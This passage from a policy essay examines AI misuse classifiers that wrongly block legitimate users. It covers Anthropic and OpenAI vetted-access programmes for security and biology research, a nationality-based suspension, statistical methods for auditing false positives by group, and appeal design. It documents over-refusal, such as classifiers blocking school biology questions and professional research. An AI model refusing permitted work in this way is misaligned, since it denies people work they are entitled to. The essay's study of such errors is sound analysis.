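| Work it permits | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming software flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
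| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals on a paid plan | Organisations with an Enterprise or API account | Organisations with an Enterprise or API account |
| Main proof | Identity or business check, description of the work, secure logins | Also staff background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of past testing | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
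| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target wait | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Anthropic decides applications for the first two tiers itself and reviews those for the third with the US government. Someone who applies for a higher tier may get a lower one in the meantime. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but the rules describe no way to have anyone else review the decision.

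OpenAI's programme, now part of its cybersecurity suite Daybreak, has a Blue tier for everyday defensive work and a Red tier for advanced authorised testing. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, pass an identity check, and have a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that confirms who is signing in. Companies go through a separate review.

OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion could count against a small business that only wants to protect itself. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

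Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red. An individual approved only for Blue who uses one of these newer models therefore faces the same safeguards as someone who never applied. Red also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model, but its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval.

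Applicants whom OpenAI turns down have little recourse. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it, though some applicants get another attempt. The company has removed some individuals' Blue access because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to apply again under the current requirements, but didn't promise to restore their access.

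### The biology programmes

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is for life sciences organisations. Once verified, they can use the company's most capable models for internal research and development, according to Anthropic's help page on Opus 5. The main one is now Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Neither page lists the documents an applicant needs, gives a waiting time or explains what to do after a refusal. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government, but these pages don't make clear whether the government is involved in deciding each application.

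OpenAI has two levels of access for biology. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lets vetted organisations use OpenAI's mainline models for legitimate life sciences work, and asks for details of the organisation and the proposed use. The more capable level is GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says organisations need an Enterprise or Business agreement to request it, while laboratories at US universities can apply through a separate academic plan. An organisation that OpenAI turns down may be eligible later, according to OpenAI's *Request access* form.

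Public health teams can also get access through OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, which offers free use of the model for defensive projects such as disease surveillance and developing medical countermeasures.

### Five applicants

These programmes suit pharmaceutical companies best. Such companies do the research that the biology programmes describe, and they can easily prove that they exist. Those that already have an Enterprise agreement with OpenAI can also request GPT-Rosalind.

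Its access is less certain if it is outside the United States. As of September, Anthropic had opened Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations and was working with the government to add others. The page for Mythos 5.2 includes neither that limit nor a commitment to access abroad. OpenAI extended GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide in June (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). It is also unclear whether Anthropic counts a contract laboratory's work for clients as "internal" research. The cybersecurity programme requires separate approval for client work.

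A university laboratory does legitimate research too, but it may not control the account or the contract. In the OpenAI forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user doing diabetes research complains that small laboratories can't get Enterprise access for administrative or funding reasons, and that many life scientists pay for personal accounts instead. "Biology is being monopolized," the user writes. OpenAI's academic plan answers part of this complaint, but only for laboratories in the United States. Laboratories elsewhere would need an Enterprise or Business agreement.

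Anthropic's help page doesn't specify whether a single laboratory can apply to the biology programme or the university has to. Proving that you are a scientist doesn't necessarily give you access to more capable models. In August 2026, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted seats to academic and nonprofit laboratories whose principal investigator it had verified, but biologists and chemists on that plan still had to use the less capable Opus models for their professional work.

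An independent security researcher has better access than an independent biologist. She can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access if she has a paid plan, a photo ID and a phone that can take a selfie, and she may hear back in two days. That tier covers malware analysis and bug bounty work. Writing exploits or running penetration tests requires Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals.

She could set up a company, but a small testing firm normally needs a registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. A one-person firm could avoid those conditions if it had recently been credited, in its own name, with reporting a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It would still need a suitable account and the security controls for that tier. OpenAI's Red tier isn't open to her as an individual.

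Students' access depends on their subject. A biology student with no laboratory has no obvious programme to join, since both companies write their biology rules for organisations. Better classifiers now interfere less with everyday coursework, but an unusual question about toxins may still go to a weaker model. A computer security student over 18 could apply to either company as an individual. Anthropic's examples of individual applicants are researchers, bug bounty hunters and people who maintain open-source software, and it is unclear whether coursework counts as security work. A 17-year-old who enters hacking competitions can't join Daybreak.

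A scientist in a country that the provider doesn't serve is excluded before anyone looks at her work, because every programme requires an account or agreement with the provider. OpenAI may not offer Daybreak everywhere it offers ChatGPT, and it doesn't approve individuals where Daybreak is unavailable. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the legal environment, the risk of diversion and the risk of compelled access among its reasons for refusing an organisation. The last concern is reasonable, because a government could force a laboratory to hand over its account, but the scientist can't change her country's laws by submitting evidence.

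The rules are less clear about a scientist from a country the provider does not serve who works in one it does. Anthropic's list concerns where an organisation operates, not the nationality of its staff, but in June 2026 nationality was what mattered.

### What happened when access depended on nationality

The US export controls of 12 June covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Blocking foreign internet connections would not have been enough, since a Canadian postdoctoral researcher in Boston would still have got through. The order also took effect immediately. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

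The order therefore had a false positive rate of 100% for Americans. If a company can't tell who a rule applies to, it can obey the rule only by blocking everyone. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 19 days.

Organisations that the government could approve by name did slightly better. On 26 June, the government cleared a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5, five days before Fable 5 returned to the public. Anthropic's other partners, including those abroad, waited longer for Mythos.

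Today's programmes would only partly solve the problem if the government issued the same order again. Anthropic accepts a driving licence as proof of identity, and a licence usually doesn't show citizenship. In an organisation, an administrator adds the users, so Anthropic may know the organisation's registration number without knowing each user's nationality. Anthropic would have to collect passports or similar documents from many people, and some eligible Americans don't have such documents.

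Nationality is also a poor guide to what a person intends to do. The order would have stopped a French vaccine researcher while allowing an American extortionist to continue. A government that worries more about rival states pressuring their citizens than about individual criminals has a real reason for such a rule. But the false positives result from the rule itself, so better identity checks would not remove them.

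### Whether vetting cures the false positive problem

The developers' best reply to these exclusions is that without vetting, there would be less access overall. Early in 2026, Anthropic offered its Mythos models only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, all of which first had to meet security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. Now an individual with a paid plan and a photo ID can apply to use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work. Loosening the public gate enough to allow the same work would also have let unvetted people do it.

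This argument is convincing for penetration testing and for research on dangerous pathogens, where the danger depends on who is asking. It is much weaker for requests that are harmless whoever makes them, such as the school biology questions that Fable 5 blocked at launch.

Users who pass vetting can also still be wrongly blocked. Anthropic warns approved security staff that requests their tier allows may still be refused, and its cybersecurity programme leaves the biology safeguards in place. A drug company with a security team would need both the cybersecurity and biology programmes.

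The number of people the programmes help is unknown. The companies' programme pages give no totals for applications, approvals or refusals, and the few published waiting times are targets rather than results. In October, Anthropic aimed to answer every applicant to its cybersecurity programme within seven business days. By December, its target was shorter for Defense Access and longer for Red Team Access, and it attributed further delays in Red Team Access to high demand. OpenAI gives no target for Daybreak.

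The effect on the total burden can be small even if the company approves most applicants. In the earlier example, 500 specialists each lost 13 hours a month. Suppose 300 of them work for eligible organisations, half of those apply, and the company approves 80% of the applicants. Then 120 people get access. Even if they are never wrongly blocked again, the total burden falls by only 24%, from 6,500 hours a month to 4,940, because the other 380 specialists still lose 13 hours each.

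A programme may also make it easier for the company to leave the public gate strict. If the burden on those 380 people rose by about a third, the specialists' total burden would return to its original level, and people without special access would bear all of it. The company would probably hear fewer complaints, since its largest customers would no longer be affected.

Anthropic's record so far is mixed on this point. While it was building its programmes, it also made its public safeguards more precise for everyday medical questions and for finding software flaws, so vetting hasn't stopped it from improving them. For professional biology, though, it kept the block and directed researchers to the programme. OpenAI's older *Life Science Research Special Access Program* has the same limitation. OpenAI admits there that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers, but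 it offers relief only to select institutions with service agreements. These institutions have to ask their account representative for an application, and a researcher on a personal account is unlikely to have one.

Applying also takes more work per person for small applicants. If the paperwork and security changes take 40 hours, a firm with 50 testers spends 48 minutes per tester, while someone working alone spends the full 40 hours. Large organisations face other problems, such as Anthropic's seat limits. If a company using Anthropic's developer console exceeds the seat limit for Red Team Access, all its workspaces lose the programme's benefits until it is back within the limit, so one administrator's mistake can cut off 75 colleagues.

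Applicants must also provide personal data. An individual may have to submit an identity document and a selfie to do work that previously required no proof of entitlement. Red Team Access adds background checks on employees. Anthropic also requires members of its cybersecurity programme to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse, by default for 30 days with Mythos models. A researcher who has found an unpatched flaw in a hospital's software has good reason to keep the details off another company's servers.

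Some organisations are already exempt from data retention and can remain so. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would let eligible organisations store the data on infrastructure they control. The independent researcher, who has no such infrastructure, would have to accept data retention or remain subject to the public classifier.

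## What an audit of a gating classifier should require

Researchers who pass vetting get looser safeguards, but everyone else depends on the accuracy of the public gate, which operators seldom measure for each group. An auditor can measure it by sending cases known to be harmless through the gate and counting how many it blocks in each group. The auditor then tracks the people the gate blocked to see whether they eventually gained access.

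### Deciding who should get through

Before seeing any results, the auditor should write down who or what is entitled to pass. For a site with an age limit of 18, that is every adult, including those under the challenge age, and for a comment page, it is every comment that the published rules allow. An operator that settles the definition afterwards can relabel its errors as correct blocks, for example by deciding that the rules had always banned reclaimed slurs.

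The auditor should also choose the groups in advance. Good candidates are groups that have fared badly under similar gates, groups that discrimination law protects, and people who need the service for their work. Even if the gate is fair, an auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one apparent gap. Searching widely is still worthwhile because nobody can list every vulnerable group beforehand, but the auditor should retest any unexpected gap on new cases before anyone acts on it.

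### Collecting harmless cases

An auditor of an age gate can recruit adults and check their documents, but for a text classifier somebody has to judge whether each request is harmful. A few wrong labels can badly distort the measured false positive rate when the true rate is low. Suppose a gate stops 1% of harmless requests and 90% of harmful ones, and 1% of the test requests labeled harmless are actually harmful. The gate will stop about 1.9% of the test set, so its false positive rate will look nearly twice as high as it is.

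Specialists should therefore re-review every case the gate stopped, which takes little work because there are few of them. The auditor should mix in some cases that passed without revealing which are which, since reviewers who know that the gate stopped a case may look for reasons to agree with the decision.

Another method is to check a sample of the gate's own flags. Suppose a gate flags 5,100 of 1,000,000 requests, and specialists judge a random 400 of those flags. If 392 turn out to be harmless, about 5,000 of all the flags are wrong and the false positive rate is about 0.5%. Finding 392 wrong blocks by sending in harmless requests would take about 78,000 requests, so checking flags is much less work. But it misses people who have learned not to ask, and breaking the rate down by group requires knowing how many harmless requests each group sends.

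An audit also requires records of the people a gate blocked, which an age gate may not have. The international standard for age checks, ISO/IEC 27566-1 (*Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, 2025), requires a service to log every time it grants access but makes logging denials optional. It also bars face images from the logs, which protects users' privacy but prevents anyone from checking later whether a rejected face belonged to an adult. Auditors will therefore usually need volunteers to test the gate.

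### Testing more than the model

Many wrong blocks are caused by faults outside the model. In NIST's age-estimation tests, Hanaoka and colleagues ran prototype algorithms on stored photographs, without interactive sessions. Those tests are useful for choosing a supplier, but they could not have caught the AgeVerif fault that applied the wrong threshold to British visitors.

The camera can also cause errors. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which covers software that matches two photographs of the same person, explains that the software can fail to make a match when the camera underexposes dark-skinned people or hasn't been adjusted for someone very tall or very short. An age gate that compares a selfie with an identity document relies on the same kind of matching, so it can reject an adult even if the age estimate is right.

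Technical failures also keep eligible people out. ISO/IEC calls for systems to deny access by default when they fail, which keeps children out during an outage but also turns away adults. People with old phones or weak connections probably run into these failures more often. The auditor should count every eligible person who doesn't get in, whatever the reason, and record the cause so that the operator knows what to fix.

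To test the whole gate around a misuse classifier, an auditor should use ordinary accounts in the real product, with attached files and long conversations. The auditor should record fallbacks and delays as well as refusals. Some test accounts should send many requests, because a gate that restricts whole accounts may handle the hundredth harmless request differently from the first.

### How many cases each group needs

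Suppose the auditor wants to tell a false positive rate of 1% in one group from 2% in another. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm if the rates are equal, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (statisticians call this 80% power). The number of harmless cases needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. For 1% and 2%, this gives about 2,300.

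An operator can show with 95% confidence that a classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1% by testing it on 3,000 harmless cases and finding no wrong blocks. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no wrong blocks in *n* cases would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about 3,000 cases.

| What the auditor wants to show | Harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% in one group, 10% in another | 430 per group |
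| 1% in one group, 2% in another | 2,300 per group |
| 1% in one group, 1.5% in another | 7,700 per group |
| 0.1% in one group, 0.2% in another | 23,500 per group |
| Rate below 1% | 300 without an error |
| Rate below 0.1% | 3,000 without an error |

The zero-error test can fail a gate that meets the limit. A gate with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would make at least one error in 3,000 cases 78% of the time. After one error, the auditor needs about 4,700 cases in total to support the same claim, and after two, about 6,300. The auditor should fix the number of cases in advance, because an operator that keeps adding cases until the result looks good will eventually pass.

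These figures assume that each case comes from a different person. If one person supplies several, those results tend to be similar, so the sample provides less information than its size suggests. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases per person and *ρ* measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 (no more similar than results from different people) to 1 (identical). If 100 biologists each supply 23 requests and *ρ* is 0.3, the 2,300 requests provide about as much information as 300 independent ones.

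### Small and overlapping groups

Some groups are too small to provide a sample of 2,300 people. If the comparison group is very large, about 1,200 cases from the small group are enough to tell a 2% false positive rate from a 1% rate. With only 300 cases, the auditor would miss a true rate of 2% about three times in four, but would usually detect a rate of 3.5%. If the gate stops nobody in a sample of 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Auditors should therefore report a confidence interval for a small sample, because "no significant difference" would be misleading.

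Auditing combinations of groups requires a larger sample. Suppose an auditor of an age gate recruits 2,300 adults from each of six regions, 13,800 in all, balanced between two sexes and three age bands. That is enough to compare regions, or women with men. But each combination, such as women aged 18 to 24 born in East Asia, contains only about 380 people. Comparing two combinations of that size will reliably detect a difference between false positive rates of 1% and about 4%, but not a much smaller one. Recruiting 2,300 people for each of the 36 combinations would take nearly 83,000 people.

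A statistical model can estimate false positive rates for the small combinations by borrowing information from similar groups. This steadies the estimates but pulls those for unusual groups towards the average, so it can hide the group an auditor is looking for. It is better to recruit extra people in the few combinations where earlier evidence gives reason to worry, and to publish the raw counts for the rest. Auditors can also add together counts from several audits if the gate hasn't changed much between them.

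An audit should report each group's error rate, with its uncertainty interval, before any ratio between groups. NIST summarizes its group results for face matching in a few numbers, such as the worst group's error rate divided by the best group's. These are convenient for ranking algorithms but can mislead. If a classifier wrongly blocks one of 1,000 cases in one group and three of 1,000 in another, the ratio is three, but chance could easily produce that difference. A ratio of three could also mean 0.1% against 0.3% or 10% against 30%, which are very different burdens.

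### Following people after the block

The auditor should draw a random sample of people whom the gate wrongly stopped and find out whether they noticed, whether they tried the second check, how long it took and whether it worked. The false positive rate doesn't show how many of these people eventually got in. If 40 out of 200 sampled people never did, the estimated share who were never let in is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 26%.

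ISO/IEC recommends that providers report a completion rate, but only among people who start the process. To reach some of those who never start, an auditor can contact account holders or watch recruited adults use the gate without instructing them to finish.

Later checks can reveal errors that the first decisions alone would not. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, British officials later found that 17% of the asylum seekers they had initially assessed as adults in the second half of 2025 were children. The true share could be higher, because officials may never have rechecked some wrong decisions.

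### Testing again after every change

A new model, threshold, written rule or camera screen can change who gets stopped. ISO/IEC requires providers to determine and record accuracy for each configuration of a system, so a certificate for one configuration doesn't cover another.

A full audit after every update would be too expensive, but the operator can run the same stored harmless cases through the classifier before and after each update. Suppose the old version stops 30 of 3,000 cases and the new one stops 45, with 20 newly stopped and five newly released. If the update made no overall difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 250 times. The same totals from two separate samples would not show clearly whether the false positive rate had changed.

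If developers see a test set too often, they may train on it, and the gate will then do better on the test than in real use. The auditor should keep some cases secret and replace part of the set each year. A full audit with new cases is also necessary when the users change, such as when a service opens in another country.

### What standards and laws ask for

Several standards and laws cover parts of an audit of a gating classifier, but none of those in the table sets a maximum rate of wrong blocks for any group. The EU entries describe the laws as originally adopted.

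| Regime | Status | What it asks for on wrong blocks by group |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's open tests | Voluntary | NIST publishes the share of adults stopped by age, sex and region of birth |
| ISO/IEC 27566-1 | Voluntary | Recommends reporting an overall rate, and requires errors to be consistent across groups |
| Ofcom's criteria for age checks | Guidance on a legal duty | Methods must be fair as well as accurate, robust and reliable |
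| EU Digital Services Act, Article 15 | Law | An error rate for automated moderation, which the largest platforms must break down by language |
| EU AI Act | Law, for high-risk systems | Performance for specific groups, where appropriate |
| Australian accuracy minimums | A trade body's request | No figure proposed |

ISO/IEC 27566-1 is the most detailed on age checks, and it is free to read, according to Biometric Update's *International age assurance standard to be open, free of charge*. Like NIST, it uses "false negative" for an adult wrongly refused. It says providers "should" report this rate, which in a standard is a recommendation (requirements use "shall"). It does require errors to be consistent across groups, but only to the extent that rates are "similar", so one auditor could accept rates of 2% and 4% for two groups while another rejects them.

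A certificate can also hide the test figures. Biometric Update's *Veratad among first certified to ISO 27566 age assurance standard* (2026) describes an independent assessment of one company's technology, workflows and controls that covered accuracy, privacy, security and risk management. The certificate is useful evidence that an assessment took place, but a buyer still needs to know how many adults from each group the assessors tested and how many failed. Buyers need the same figures for a certificate under IEEE 2089.1, an engineering standard for online age verification, or from Britain's Age Check Certification Scheme.

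Biometric Update's *Age assurance standard builds out with new draft on analysis* reports that a draft of Part 3 of the ISO standard, which went to a 12-week ballot in the summer of 2026, covers sampling, demographics and how to report results. If Part 3 sets minimum sample sizes, certificates from different assessors would be much easier to compare.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) lists open questions for Parliament, including how accurate facial age estimation should be and whether independent audits should be mandatory and published. Equality law may apply if a system works less well for some groups. To rely on that law, a person would need figures on how well the system works for each group, which operators don't have to publish.

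The Age Verification Providers Association, not the government, made the Australian request for clear accuracy thresholds that Biometric Update reports. A minimum could improve checks for everyone, but if it covered only minors who get through, platforms could meet it by raising the challenge age and stopping more adults. Any such rule should limit both the minors wrongly let through and the adults wrongly stopped.

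Article 15 of the Digital Services Act is the closest thing to a legal duty to report errors in content moderation, but it requires only a possible rate of error, without separating wrong blocks from misses. A filter that misses 9,000 abusive comments and wrongly blocks 1,000 harmless ones has the same overall error rate as one that misses 1,000 and wrongly blocks 9,000. Language is also only a rough guide to group, since a breakdown by language would put speakers of African American English and standard English in the same row.

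The duty fits AI models poorly. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the Act, from May to December 2025, and notes that the official templates don't always suit such a service. A biology question that a classifier blocks in a private chat may not appear in these statistics.

The AI Act sets stricter requirements for high-risk systems, but misuse classifiers and ordinary comment filters aren't on its list of high-risk uses. Lawyers could argue either way about whether facial age estimators are covered, because the list includes some systems that sort people by biometric data.

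### The audits due by 31 December

Six AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 under the White House accord on AI safety. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the auditors are "to monitor model safety", and the companies' internal controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Neither task requires counting the biologists a classifier wrongly blocks, which suggests that the auditors won't examine false positives.

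Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are also voluntary and that no date is set for the auditors to finish. The White House announced no way to enforce them, and President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

An audit that tests whether a classifier stops dangerous requests should also include a few thousand harmless ones. Without them, the safety result means little, because a classifier that blocked everything would get a perfect score. A company could reasonably reply that a safety auditor has limited time and should use it on catastrophic risks, but the auditor has to run the classifier anyway, and adding harmless requests takes little extra work.

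### Who decides that a dual-use request is harmless

If the operator labels the test cases, every block that its rules cover will count as correct. If virologists label them, they may be too confident that their colleagues' work is safe. A mixed panel of working researchers and biosecurity specialists is better than either, if its members don't know what the gate did with each request.

Panel members will still disagree, and the auditor shouldn't settle their disputes by majority vote without reporting them. Suppose a panel judges 1,000 requests from virologists. It agrees that 600 are harmless and 100 are harmful, and splits over the other 300. The gate blocks 30 of the harmless requests and 240 of the disputed ones. The false positive rate is 5% if the auditor leaves out the disputed requests, and 30% if they all count as harmless. Publishing both figures shows readers how much the rate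 depends on the disputed requests.

The operator's best objection is that the panel sees only the text, and the same request can be harmless from one sender and dangerous from another. The auditor can answer this objection by using requests from researchers whose identities and projects have been verified. The audit should also separate classifier mistakes from blocks that followed the operator's rules, because better training can fix only the mistakes. Fixing the other blocks requires a narrower rule or a way to vet the sender.

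### Testing by group without collecting sensitive data

An auditor can test for bias without the operator recording every user's ethnicity, which could do more harm than the bias. Volunteers can tell the auditor which group they belong to, and the auditor can keep that information from the operator and delete it after the test. For text filters, the auditor can use matched pairs and test cases written by native speakers, which require no information about users.

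Volunteers may differ from real users. People who distrust face scans are less likely to sign up, and volunteers may follow instructions more carefully. Auditors can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by recruiting through several channels and comparing the volunteers' overall block rate with the rate in live use.

Guessing people's groups from names or photographs looks easier, but wrong guesses make real differences between groups look smaller. Suppose two equally large groups have true false positive rates of 1% and 2%, and the guesses are wrong for 20% of people in each. The measured rates will be 1.2% and 1.8%, and the auditor will need about 6,400 cases per group to detect the difference, instead of 2,300. Guessing can still be useful for a first look at existing data, but a small measured gap doesn't show that the true gap is small.

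### Who pays for the auditor and who picks them

Operators usually do both. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could review controls it helped design, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. The gap is real, although Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter requirements.

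An audit's scope matters even more for wrongful blocking than for safety, because an operator can avoid an embarrassing result by not asking for it. The contract should name the groups and the parts of the gate that the auditor will test, and the sample sizes. It should let the auditor publish the main findings without the operator's approval, and the fee should not depend on the result.

The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly audit by a firm that hasn't sold them related services in the previous 12 months. But the platform still chooses the auditor, and a firm that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead assign auditors from an approved list and charge the operator.

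Operators might object that an assigned auditor won't understand their systems and may leak their secrets. Both risks are real for a misuse classifier, where few people have the right expertise. Allowing operators to reject a candidate for a stated reason, such as work for a competitor, would address most of these concerns without letting them choose a sympathetic auditor.

Small services can fairly object to the cost. Labelling eight groups of 2,300 cases, with three people labelling each case at $2 a label, would cost about $110,000 before any testing. Desai warns against assessments that smaller firms can't afford. Public test sets would help because many services could share them. A British government study cited by POST found that a shortage of good, representative data was the main barrier to fairer age estimation, and concluded that the market was unlikely to fix it alone. NIST's tests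 show that a public body can hold the data and publish the results while developers take part for free.

### How much to publish

ISO/IEC separates what the public sees from what only auditors see, and keeps the methods for detecting attacks out of public statements. It also recommends publishing the date of any audit, the auditor's name and qualifications, and the main results. The same division would work for misuse classifiers. The public needs the error rates, sample sizes and intervals for each group. The exact test requests, the threshold and the techniques that got past the gate can stay with the auditor and the regulator.

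An attacker can already test for a weak spot in one language by sending the classifier a few dozen borderline questions, whereas users who are wrongly blocked cannot calculate the false positive rate themselves. This answers the strongest security objection to publishing the rate, which is that a very low rate in one language could point attackers to a weak spot. If the auditor finds a serious gap, the operator could have a fixed period, say 90 days, to repair it before that figure becomes public.

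Publishing examples is riskier than publishing rates, because a long list of requests that barely passed or barely failed would show attackers where the boundary is. A few harmless requests that were blocked by a wide margin, such as a school question about giraffes, would give attackers little information and help users recognise the problem.

### A one-page report

The report below is for an imaginary AI model with a biology classifier, and all its figures are invented. Each test case comes from a different person, and the intervals are at the 95% level.

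| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Gate tested | Biology classifier, version 4, in the public app, including fallback and account restrictions |
| Auditor | Assigned by the regulator; fixed fee paid by the operator; no other work for the operator in three years |
| Who should get through | Anyone whose request a mixed panel unanimously judged harmless |
| Disputed requests | 300 more from research biologists, of which the gate blocked 240; counting these as harmless raises their rate from 5.0% to 13.3% |
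| Cause of the 120 wrong blocks on biologists | 90 followed the operator's rules; 30 were classifier mistakes |
| Change since last audit | New training examples for clinical questions; threshold unchanged |
| Withheld from the public | Test requests, threshold and successful attacks; the regulator has all three |
| Next test | Stored cases after every update; full audit in 12 months |

| Result | General users | Clinicians | Research biologists | Bengali speakers, any occupation |
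|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless cases tested | 3,000 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly blocked | 3 | 36 | 120 | 12 |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 1.5% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Interval | 0.03–0.3% | 1.1–2.1% | 4.2–5.9% | 0.7–2.1% |
| Harmful cases missed, out of 500 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 70 |
| Harmless requests a month | 900,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| Estimated wrong blocks a month | 900 | 900 | 2,000 | 360 |
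| Average time lost per block | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 45 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Blocks never put right | 2% | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Further loss from each of these | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours | 1 hour |
| Burden a month | 84 hours | 240 hours | 4,500 hours | 168 hours |

The first three groups cover all users, and biologists account for 93% of the lost time. Most of the wrong blocks on biologists follow the operator's rules, so narrowing those rules or vetting more biologists would help them more than retraining the classifier. Bengali speakers, who are also counted in the first three groups, need a different remedy. The classifier misses 14% of harmful requests in Bengali, compared with 2% for general users, so loosening the threshold for Bengali would let even more through. The operator should train the classifier on more Bengali text and find out why 30% of the wrong blocks on Bengali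 speakers are never corrected.

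## How an appeal should work and what appeal figures show

An audit can show that a gate wrongly blocks one biologist in twenty, but it doesn't restore anyone's access. To regain access, a blocked biologist needs an appeal, in which someone who can reverse the decision reviews it.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which sorts the AI harms that people describe on social media, has a separate category for wrongful bans and missing human support. For people who can't get an appeal, the losses may include paid subscriptions, conversation histories and access they need for work.

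### The steps of an appeal

Suppose an AI company suspends a developer's account because a classifier mistook her work for hacking. A working appeal would go like this:

1. The company promptly tells her about the suspension through a channel she can still use, such as email.
2. It gives a reason specific enough for her to answer.
3. She objects through a short form, in her own language, and can attach evidence.
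4. While she waits, she keeps whatever access is safe to leave open.
5. A reviewer who played no part in the suspension examines the record and her evidence, and has the power to reverse the decision.
6. The company answers by a published deadline.
7. If she was right, the company restores the account and its contents, clears her record and refunds her for the lost time.
8. The company adds her case to the classifier's tests and looks for other people it blocked for the same reason.

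*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls this kind of process "a credible second look". It also proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any rule changes that follow, so that one person's appeal can help the next person who appeals.

A developer who appeals needs to know why her request was flagged, because otherwise she has to guess what to argue. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. This differs from advice on how to avoid a similar decision next time. The message "You violated our cybersecurity policy" gives her nothing specific to dispute. But if the company tells her that it flagged Tuesday's request for code to copy account records because the request looked like data theft, she can show that the accounts are on her own employer's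 system.

Deciding what access to allow during an appeal is the hardest step to get right, because someone planning harm could appeal just to gain a few more days. The company can usually block only the capability in dispute. The developer could read her old conversations and use a weaker model for ordinary tasks, but could not get the strong model's help with security work. If an account was used to send credible threats, the only safe access may be a copy of the owner's data.

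The deadline has to suit the length of the block. A five-day review of a seven-day suspension saves an honest user only two days.

Operators are most likely to skip the last step, although it can help the most people. If 5% of wrongly blocked people appeal, 19 others do not for each one who does. Restoring only the accounts of people who appealed leaves the others blocked.

### Feedback buttons

A thumbs-down button may improve a classifier without helping the person who clicks it. At OpenAI, for example, clicking it doesn't immediately lift the extra checks on a flagged account. Someone whose harmless requests keep getting blocked has to contact support with the exact message, the model, the time and, if possible, the request ID.

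A button for reporting the error is often enough for a single wrong refusal. Few people want a formal hearing over one question a chatbot wouldn't answer, and developers can use thousands of reports to find where the classifier fails. But operators shouldn't count these reports as appeals, because in an appeal somebody has to answer the person and be able to change the outcome.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

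The two companies' routes depend on what the gate did.

| Decision | How to object | Published deadline | What the person can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI limits API access over suspected cyber activity | Contact support | None for the review; the limit usually lasts seven days | Depends on which models are limited |
| OpenAI adds checks to an account | Contact support if harmless requests are repeatedly blocked | None | Slower answers, or a less capable model |
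| OpenAI deactivates an account | Link in the notification email, or a web form | None in general; a target of 10 business days in the UK | Can request their data |
| Anthropic bans an account | Form, after logging in | None | Data export, sometimes restricted |
| Anthropic puts an organisation on hold | "Request a review" button | None | Their own account, if it is in good standing |

Contacting support about a seven-day limit on API access helps only if OpenAI answers within a few days. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* (2026) sets a target of 10 business days for appeals and complaints in the UK. A review that took that long would end after the limit had expired.

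OpenAI asks users appealing an account deactivation for their user ID and organisation ID, which they may not have if they are locked out. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) promises that the company will reverse its action if an appeal succeeds, but says only that it "may" notify users of its reasons for acting. It also warns that misusing the complaints process can lead to penalties.

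An operator needs some defence against large numbers of junk complaints. Maynard counts about 1.5 million suspensions at YouTube for manifestly unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025 in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. But someone who never received a reason can't easily judge whether her complaint is unfounded, and the threat of a penalty may deter her from making it.

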